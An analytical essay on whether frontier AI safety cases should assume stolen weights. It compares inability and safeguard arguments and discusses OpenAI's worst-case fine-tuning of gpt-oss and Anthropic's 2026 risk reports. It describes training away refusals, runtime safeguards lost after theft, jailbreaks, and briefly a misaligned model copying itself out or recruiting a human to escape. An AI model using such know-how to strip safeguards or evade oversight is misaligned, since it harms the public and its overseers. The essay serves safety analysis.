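# Should AI Safety Cases Assume That Model Weights Will Be Stolen?

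## What a safety case is and what changes when the weights are copied

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment. More recently, researchers, governments and some AI developers have proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Many of the protections a developer can cite in a safety case run on computers the developer controls. But a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold its abilities, are files that take up perhaps a few terabytes, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model elsewhere and alter it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a safety case should assume that somebody will obtain such a copy, and the answer depends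 largely on what kind of argument the developer is making.

### The form of the argument

The UK nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering methods to AI. Before safety cases spread, developers in sectors such as energy and transport mostly had to show that a design followed set rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system.

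AI researchers usually take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be convincing, clear and sound, and it has to show that the system is safe when used for one particular application in one particular environment. Theft can change both the application and the environment, so an argument about a chatbot behind a login page does not cover the same model on someone else's servers.

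Buhl and colleagues break the definition of a safety case into four parts: the scope in which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. In their sketch for a frontier model, the scope includes access through the developer's online interface and monitoring by an AI assistant that flags suspicious use to staff. The objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

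A fuller example comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine an assistant that could, without protections, help people cause some large-scale harm. Much shortened, their case runs:

- Claim: the assistant does not raise the risk of this class of harm above a threshold T.
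  - Sub-claim 1: it could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway. Evidence: experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities.
  - Sub-claim 2: while the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, risk along that pathway stays below T. Evidence: attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards, and a model that turns the results into a risk estimate.
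  - Sub-claim 3: the safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, throughout the deployment. Evidence: the developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them.

The assumption about theft sits in the last half-sentence, and the rest of the case leans on it more heavily than its position suggests. The risk estimate shows why. Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors write yearly risk as

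R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of time that would-be attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards enter the calculation only by costing attackers time. Someone who needs r answers from the model, and can get Q a day from an unprotected version, needs r/Q days. With safeguards on, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. If E(r) is long enough, few people will persist.

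For someone who holds the weights, E(r) no longer grows with the number of requests. It shrinks to the one-off effort of removing whatever protections came with the copy, and the estimate moves back towards that for the unprotected model. In the example, the developer promises to repair the safeguards, or as a last resort restrict access, within a month of a warning. A simulation in the paper supports that deadline, because risk took three months to cross the threshold after a total collapse of the safeguards. But these procedures fail when the weights are stolen, since the developer cannot restrict access to somebody else's copy. Even sub-claim 1 becomes doubtful. It concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a group able to steal weights from a leading AI company is unlikely to fit that description.

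The example was meant to cover protections on a developer-run service, so none of this is a mistake in it. But it does show how much of a safety case can depend on a single line about outsiders.

### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, even if someone misuses it. In a safeguard argument, such as the case above, the developer concedes that the model has this ability but claims that protections keep people, or the model, from using it.

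*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inability argument works. A red team (people hired to think and act like attackers) lists the ways the model could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it, for instance if its developer had published the weights. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins that a model would have to manage before it could carry out the real plans. Evaluators fine-tune the model on these tasks (train it further on them) and check that it still fails. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example for cyberattacks. The top claim is that the system cannot give attackers meaningful help, and one supporting claim is that it scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities.

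An argument of this kind already covers theft. Clymer, Gabrieli and their co-authors require it to hold even for a system on "unmonitored servers" with plenty of computing power. Theft changes little, provided that the evaluators tried about as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the thief will.

That condition gets harder to meet over time because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools, which can make an old model more useful than it was when tested. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a margin that covers a year of expected improvement, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case. A developer who cannot make the new case can withdraw a hosted model, but anyone with a stolen copy can keep using it.

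Safeguard arguments are far more vulnerable to weight theft. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses how control measures, such as monitoring the model's actions, can support a safety case for models that might covertly work against their developers. Arguments of this kind depend on the measures always being in use, and the paper names weight theft as a major way they could stop being used.

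The distinction matters more now that developers can no longer argue, for some harms, that their models are incapable of causing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, records that in 2025 several developers either saw early warning signs in their tests or could not rule out that new models had crossed thresholds for dangerous capability. These developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution, which made their argument for safety depend more on protections that might not be copied along with the weights.

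### Where the protections live

A thief needs little besides the weights to run a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements. The first is computing power, which it says costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The second is the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

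Whether a thief gets a protection along with the model's abilities depends on where that protection is located. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that operate while the model is running. A third group of protections belongs to neither the model nor its developer. The table sorts common protections by location.

| Protection | Where it lives | After a theft |
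|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Developer's systems | Lost at once |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer's systems | Lost at once |
| Identity checks and account bans | Developer's systems | Lost at once |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | Developer's systems | Lost at once; the copy stays as it was |
| Refusal training | Weights | Comes with the copy; an attacker can try to train it away |
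| Knowledge removed after training | Weights | Still missing at first; an attacker can try to train it back in |
| Knowledge kept out by filtering the training data | Weights | Still missing at first; an attacker can try to teach it |
| Defences in wider society, such as screening of DNA orders | Outside both | Remain |

A thief needs no skill to defeat the safeguards in the first four rows. A classifier is a separate program between the user and the model, and the thief can run the model without it. The thief can also do without the logs, the identity checks and the staff who read alerts. These are all runtime safeguards, and much of the evidence in current safeguard arguments concerns them.

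Copied weights keep the effects of refusal training. This training makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying ability in place, so an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites work in which relatively few training examples were enough to do this, and warns that a thief could distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

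Removing knowledge is a different sort of measure because it aims to make the model unable to help, not just unwilling. How well it holds up after a theft depends on how thorough the removal was. Shah and colleagues offer a demanding standard, which is that restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A capability limit that met this standard would support an inability argument even after a theft, while one that only hid the knowledge would behave more like a refusal.

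The defences in the last row target the harm itself. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check an order against lists of dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used a stolen model. A safety case can still count such defences after a theft, but it should not rely heavily on them without evidence, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested.

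### Who takes the weights

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control, can happen by three routes, all of which appear in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). An outsider can break in, an insider such as an employee with access can carry the weights out or let someone else in, or the model can copy itself to an outside server. These routes can also combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it get out.

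A safety case needs different evidence for theft by people and escape by the model. In their example, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues split the claim that all weights will stay on the company's servers into a separate branch for each. Outside auditors can test the theft branch by attacking the company's security. The escape branch also depends on what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The consequences differ too, because a human thief gains a tool to use, while a model that has copied itself may already be acting on its own.

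For human attackers there is a common scale. RAND defined five security levels, each by the most capable kind of operation that a developer's defences can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations.
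- SL5: most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

The levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, so a developer at SL2 has not claimed it can stop a disgruntled employee. For the first four levels, RAND asked that a system "can likely" thwart the attacker, but for SL5 it asked only that someone could plausibly claim the system would. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, uses similarly cautious wording. A statement such as "our weights are secure to SL3" is therefore a claim about only some attackers, and the rest of the safety case is still vulnerable to the others.

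### Three meanings of "assume theft"

People who say that a safety case should assume theft can mean quite different things, and the phrase hides the difference well.

People who say a safety case should assume theft may mean that theft is certain to happen sooner or later, so the developer should plan for it as for any other known event. A few of the specialists RAND interviewed were similarly pessimistic and held that no system could ever seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Even if they are right, theft is certain only if a capable attacker will also choose to target this particular model while it is still worth having.

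They may instead mean that the argument has to hold even if the weights are stolen, however unlikely theft is. Evaluators already treat inability arguments this way when they fine-tune a model as if its weights were public. If the conclusion does not hold under that condition, the safety case fails.

Or they may mean that theft is one branch of the argument, with a probability attached. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that a developer can put a probability on each claim in a safety case and combine them into an overall estimate. In the simplest version,

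total risk = (1 − q) · (risk if the weights stay put) + q · (risk if someone takes them)

where q is the probability of theft over the period in question.

How a safety case treats theft greatly affects what a developer must show. Suppose the threshold is one in ten million a year, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Suppose also, for illustration, that the probability of theft, q, is one in a hundred and the risk without theft is negligible. If the case treats theft as a branch, the risk after theft can be as high as one in a hundred thousand a year. If it treats theft as certain, or as a condition to survive, the risk from the stolen model can be no higher than one in ten million a year, a limit a hundred times stricter.

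Assuming that theft is certain and requiring the safety case to hold even if the weights are stolen lead to the same test here, but for different reasons, and different evidence would change their supporters' minds. Proof that a developer could keep out even the most capable states would refute the claim that theft is certain, but not the requirement, which is a rule about how cautious to be. If the case instead treats theft as one possible outcome, it depends on an estimate of q, the probability of theft, and on when the theft happens, because a stolen copy keeps adding risk in every later year that someone can use it.

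Three competing views on how developers should write safety cases differ mostly over which of these meanings is right.

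## The view that every safety case should survive theft

On the strictest of the three views, a safety case must hold even if someone steals the weights, no matter how low the probability of theft (q).

### The argument in steps

1. Capable attackers want the weights of frontier models.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop these attackers.
3. Nobody can undo a theft, because the developer cannot recall or repair somebody else's copy.
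4. Runtime safeguards stop applying to a stolen copy, and the thief can try to train away the protections inside it.
5. A safety case has to cover the conditions that the system can be expected to meet.
6. So a case that works only while the weights stay put does not show that the model is safe.

Attackers have a clear motive to steal weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could handle AI-related security threats, uses stolen weights as one of its planning scenarios and notes that a thief could sometimes run the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Attackers may still wait for a better model. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Banerjee points out that developers would probably tighten security after a theft,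 so an attacker might get only one chance.

The claim that developers cannot stop theft is strongest when the thief is one of the most capable states, whose attacks AI data centres may be unable to withstand. It is much weaker for ordinary criminals. Hardly anyone disputes that theft is irreversible, but a state that steals a model may keep it to itself rather than let it spread.

Step 5 is the easiest to dispute. Engineers do not design for every conceivable event, and a developer could argue that theft by a top intelligence service is one they can leave out. The usual reply is that theft is deliberate. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point and can try again after failing. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and it makes sense to ask what happens if the attacker succeeds.

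Several writers have defended parts of this argument. Dan Braun argues that work on runtime safeguards loses much of its value if someone steals the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) lists leaks and theft among the reasons developers cannot manage risk through safeguards alone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models roughly as the US licenses aircraft designs, recommends that regulators step in early in development, partly to prevent theft. A model can be worth stealing before anyone deploys it, so a safety case written only for deployment may come too late.

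However, one can take theft seriously without concluding that every safety case should survive it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes matching security to the interest of likely attackers, including states. Developers would still assume that the weights will not be stolen, and would try to make that assumption true.

### Precedents in older fields

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now take this to mean they should assume an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. An army cannot hide the design of a machine that thousands of soldiers use, but it can change a short key overnight.

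Model weights are more like a cipher machine's design than its key, because a developer needs them on many servers to run a service and can replace them only by training a new model. A safety case that depends on keeping them secret therefore has the weakness that Kerckhoffs wanted to avoid. But a cipher whose design leaks is still protected by its key, while ordinary stolen weights have no such protection. Researchers are trying to add a similar protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that encrypt a model's parameters and manage the keys on the processors, so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a frontier-scale model. Kerckhoffs's principle describes what a theft-proof design would look like, but it doesn't show that developers can build one.

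Network engineers have a similar-sounding rule, "assume breach". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built it into its 2020 guidance on zero-trust architecture. NIST advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already on their network, and not to trust a user or device just because it is in the building or on the internal network. The system checks each request and grants only the access the task needs.

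This precedent supports the view less than its name suggests. Organisations assume a breach so that they can protect their most valuable assets from the intruder. An AI company following the rule would assume that an attacker controls an employee's laptop, and make sure that nobody can export weights from it. That is a good reason to improve internal security, but it does not involve assuming that the weights have already been stolen.

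Nuclear regulators use a "design-basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. The operator cannot avoid this duty by arguing that such an attack is unlikely. This supports fixing the attacker in advance and leaving q out of the argument. But the operator has to show that guards and barriers would stop the attackers, not that stolen plutonium would be harmless. US rules also excuse nuclear plant operators from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. A safety case on this model would name an attacker and show that the weights are secure against it, so the nuclear example supports relying on security, within limits, and counts against the strict view.

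### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers who publish their weights cannot rely on runtime safeguards, so any sound argument for release should also hold if the weights are stolen. OpenAI produced one of the most detailed examples in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version of the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result.

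They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's training tools. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

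The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought the refusal rate close to zero while preserving the model's scores on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it worked and gave it a mixture of public and in-house datasets. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they made extra training material for that skill. They had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

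For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

Three open-weight comparison models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) represented what an attacker could already download. The closed model o3 was a reference point for absolute danger, because OpenAI had judged it to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

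| Test | What it measures | gpt-oss after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Above the expert baseline, having scored zero when it refused; level with the open-weight models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how and troubleshooting | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
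| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3; above the open-weight models |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Knowledge of pathogens and laboratory work | About level with o3 on average; roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Hard hacking exercises | Slight gain, within the margin of error; below o3 |
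| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks on a simulated network | Zero without hints, like every other model tested |

Adversarial training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither made much difference to hacking. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and it failed them mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help in principle, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching code offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

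In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The company released the weights. Its reasoning amounts to an inability argument: a well-funded attacker could not push gpt-oss much beyond o3, o3 was below the danger level, and public models could already do nearly as much. None of these claims depends on the weights staying secure, so a developer can write a safety case that holds even if the weights are stolen, at least for some models.

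The evidence for this case has gaps. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The three open-weight models did not get the same adversarial training, but this makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the result is conservative.

The definition of High is a bigger problem. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One of the six that METR considered most urgent asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered gpt-oss compared with o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3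 was below the High threshold.

The assumed attacker may also be too weak for a safety case about theft. METR noted that its review did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. A few million dollars is a generous budget for most people who download a free model, but an intelligence service that can steal weights from a leading developer could probably spend far more on altering them.

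### What open-weight developers have done since

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes its own tests, work by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the worst the model could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also reports tests of versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling would not add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. The card also reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that users add their own filters instead of relying on refusals.

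In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 24.4%. Selected security partners used the model in controlled settings before Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were published, it would have no control over how people used or modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

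Delaying a model's publication gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, which can reduce the harm the model does once it is published. Such a delay adds little to a safety case that assumes theft, because the thief decides when to take the weights.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, offers a more useful method. They went through an existing framework for frontier models, marked each measure that relies on the developer's control, and looked for a substitute. They removed identity checks, filters on the developer's interface and oversight of customers. They then judged the model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously altered versions. Anyone writing a safety case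 to survive theft could use the same procedure, but it would need additions for models that might act against their developers. The framework omits loss of control from its account of how open release changes risk, for lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

These examples show that safety cases can survive theft mainly for the models that thieves have least reason to steal. The altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI already offered to customers, and Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling is not among the most capable models. Both developers relied partly on the argument that similar abilities were already public. A developer could not make that part of the argument for a closed model that is well ahead of anything available for download.

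### Whether the view forbids too much

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Restricting access can also be part of the protection. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers. That restriction would not stop someone who stole the weights from using the model. Under the strict view, then, neither model is likely to have a valid safety case, and the people who defend computer systems would lose the use of both.

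A supporter can accept this result and say that nobody should build such models until they would be safe even if stolen. This position is coherent, but it gives up large benefits to avoid a theft that may never happen. A milder answer is that a failed safety case need not lead to a ban. A regulator could learn from it that the model is safe only if its weights are not stolen, and still allow the model. But the regulator would then need another reason to approve it, presumably the quality of the developer's security.

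Developers might also be able to remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. Thinking Machines Lab wants to find out whether this works for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, though an attacker might restore them by retraining the model. The approach suits biology better than cybersecurity. Most users don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but finding security flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to exploit.

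Better defences in the wider world could make the ban temporary. Tse and colleagues let their risk thresholds depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so the same model might fail this year and pass later, once hospitals and power companies have repaired their software. A safety case can rely on such defences, provided they are in place before the theft.

Applying the test only before deployment is also a problem, because an attacker can steal an undeployed model from the developer's servers. A developer that fails the test and cancels the launch loses the model's benefits but still faces much of the risk from theft. To prevent that risk, the developer would have to apply the test before training finishes, as the early regulation proposed in *Certified Safe* would allow. The safety case would then have to rest on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, because nobody can run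 an experiment like OpenAI's on a model that does not exist yet.

The objection shows that surviving theft should not be an absolute requirement for every safety case. It is a much weaker argument against testing whether a safety case would survive theft and telling decision-makers the result.

### Whether the view weakens security

If a safety case gets no credit for keeping the weights secure, developers have one less reason to invest in security, which can slow their work considerably. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes researchers at a highly secure company who must wait for approval to run experiments and cannot run some at all. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly argues that a company that sharply raises its security while its competitors do not will slow down its research and products. It may also face no consequences for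 a breach, since the public might not find out. Because these incentives are so weak, requiring safety cases to prove good security could do some good, and developers would lose that incentive if every safety case had to assume theft.

Developers would still have commercial reasons to protect their weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could put a developer's business at risk and wipe out years of technological advantage. But a company that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

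A better reply is that regulators can require developers to protect their weights with strong security and also to make a safety case that does not depend on that security. An army can likewise keep a cipher's design secret while insisting that the cipher stay secure if the design leaks. Requiring both would restore the incentive to protect the weights, as long as somebody enforces the security rule.

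Even then, the two requirements would work poorly together for the most dangerous models. Suppose a developer improves the defences of a model like Astra from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, enough to stop most standard operations by state hackers. Far fewer attackers could now steal the weights, but the model would still fail the theft test. The strict view implies that the developer should give up the model, but it provides no way to measure how much safer the extra security has made everyone else.

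## The view that security can carry part of the argument

Most leading developers count security as part of their safety argument, which the strict view does not allow. They name the attackers they expect, argue that those attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and rely on runtime safeguards for everyone who can reach the model only through the developer's own service. A company that argues this way can deploy a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

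### When the thief and the misuser are different people

The approach makes most sense when the people who would cause a harm are not the people who could steal a model. A lone extremist who wants help with a known pathogen has little money and no hacking team. Such a person can try to trick a chatbot, but classifiers and monitoring are meant to stop that. An intelligence service may well be able to steal the weights, but a safety case about lone extremists has to consider that theft only if the service might pass the weights on.

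The approach also lets a developer count partial progress. With each step up RAND's scale, the safety case covers more attackers, and a regulator can see which ones the developer has added. Nuclear operators argue similarly about their guards and barriers. In return, the developer has to say plainly which attackers it has left out, and why.

### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one of the fullest examples. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. Theft matters most for the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons.

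Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers, which it calls AI Safety Levels. Weaker models get the baseline protections of ASL-2, and stronger ones get the classifiers and tighter security of ASL-3. Anthropic makes an inability argument for the ASL-2 models, claiming that they would give little help to a weapon-maker who had full access to them.

Part of the evidence is a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score and a little under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. Every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out serious danger from Opus 4, and it has kept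 models of similar or greater ability under ASL-3 ever since.

The ASL-2 argument should survive a theft reasonably well, because the people in the trial used roughly what a thief would have on the first day. The ASL-3 models need a safeguard argument. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and its classifiers are there to block them. The company then lists eight ways in which somebody might get sustained help anyway, one of which it redacted. It considers a widely known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) the most likely. Two others involve theft:

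- Threat variant 5: the weapon-maker steals the weights and runs a private copy without the ASL-3 safeguards.
- Threat variant 6: somebody else steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards fairly widely available, and the weapon-maker uses that.

Anthropic responds to variant 5 by arguing that most attackers would find the theft very challenging. It also judges variant 6 unlikely, because the thief would have to steal the weights and then spread the model without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down.

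These answers are not equally good, and it helps to write the two probabilities out:

P(variant 5) = P(a weapon-maker steals the weights)

P(variant 6) = P(anyone else steals them) · P(the thief spreads them) · P(a weapon-maker gets a copy in time)

where the last two probabilities each assume that the earlier steps have happened. Security evidence bears directly on variant 5, because a small group with limited resources is the kind of attacker that Anthropic's defences aim to stop. In variant 6 the thief can be anyone, including a foreign state or an employee, and Anthropic says openly that it does not claim to stop the most capable of these. So the difficulty of theft counts for less, and the argument rests mainly on what happens afterwards.

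A state that stole the model might keep it to itself, which would help. Anthropic's confidence that it could shut down a leaked version is harder to accept. Anthropic could ask a hosting company to take down a public website, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, and it might never learn of a thief who sold the model privately.

The example misuse safety case that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote with the UK AI Security Institute has a similar gap. It assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. In variant 6 no one needs both, because the model passes from a person who is able to steal it to another who has the motive to misuse it.

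### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

ASL-3 security aims to stop most non-state attackers, among them criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In February Anthropic put three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about;
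- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The term is slightly misleading because the definition depends on a person's permissions, not their skill, so it covers a disgruntled engineer of ordinary ability whose job gives them access. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, which suggests that ASL-3 aims somewhat lower than SL3, even though the numbers match.

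The company describes ten controls against the attackers who remain in scope. Some make the weights harder to reach. A second employee must approve access requests, staff log in with physical security keys, and only approved software runs on their devices. Other controls limit what an intruder can do once inside. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a stolen password is of little use on the thief's own computer.

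Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and an intruder can send out 100 megabits per second. Copying the weights would take about 44 hours. At a tenth of that speed it would take more than 18 days, during which automated monitoring could detect the transfer. This makes weights easier to protect than a small file such as a password file, though an insider could avoid the network altogether by copying them to a storage device.

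Anthropic tests its case against a standard that it recommends for the whole industry. The standard applies to developers whose models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. These developers should offer "a strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing its weights. Anthropic concluded that it met this standard. Its case therefore has to address theft, which many safety arguments do not. But the standard covers only small-scale misusers, and the security precautions it calls for are against "opportunistic theft".

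### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published six months after the first, again covers human thieves. It also lists weight security, alongside sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models, so the same defences now have to support arguments about both theft and escape.

The scope stayed much the same. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, it still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

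Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences, and better models attract better attackers. The company has also been tightening its checks on customers and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers (distillation). As these legitimate-looking routes close, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

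That last point is a problem for any safety case that treats security and safeguards as separate layers. If better safeguards push determined people towards theft, security will have to withstand more attempts, and an assessment of it made before the safeguards improved may be too optimistic.

The August report also showed how the safeguard layer can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological classifiers were switched off for all traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers. According to ai.rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped their warnings from being logged.

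Anthropic wrote its February report during this gap. It said then that exemptions from the classifiers applied to a few hundred people, apart from one large life-sciences customer and a product for US government users with security clearances. It later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company still downgraded its February verdict.

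In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a software flaw to obtain an access key for Mythos Preview, then a restricted model. They never reached the weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been reachable for roughly two weeks. The response to variant 6 depends on Anthropic promptly discovering a leaked model, and this incident is only mildly encouraging evidence that it would.

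Outsiders can check little of this, so the public has to take the security half of the safety case largely on trust. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten security controls without identifying which six. There are good reasons to hide a security system's weak points from thieves. But the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had not used its power to request an external review of the August report.

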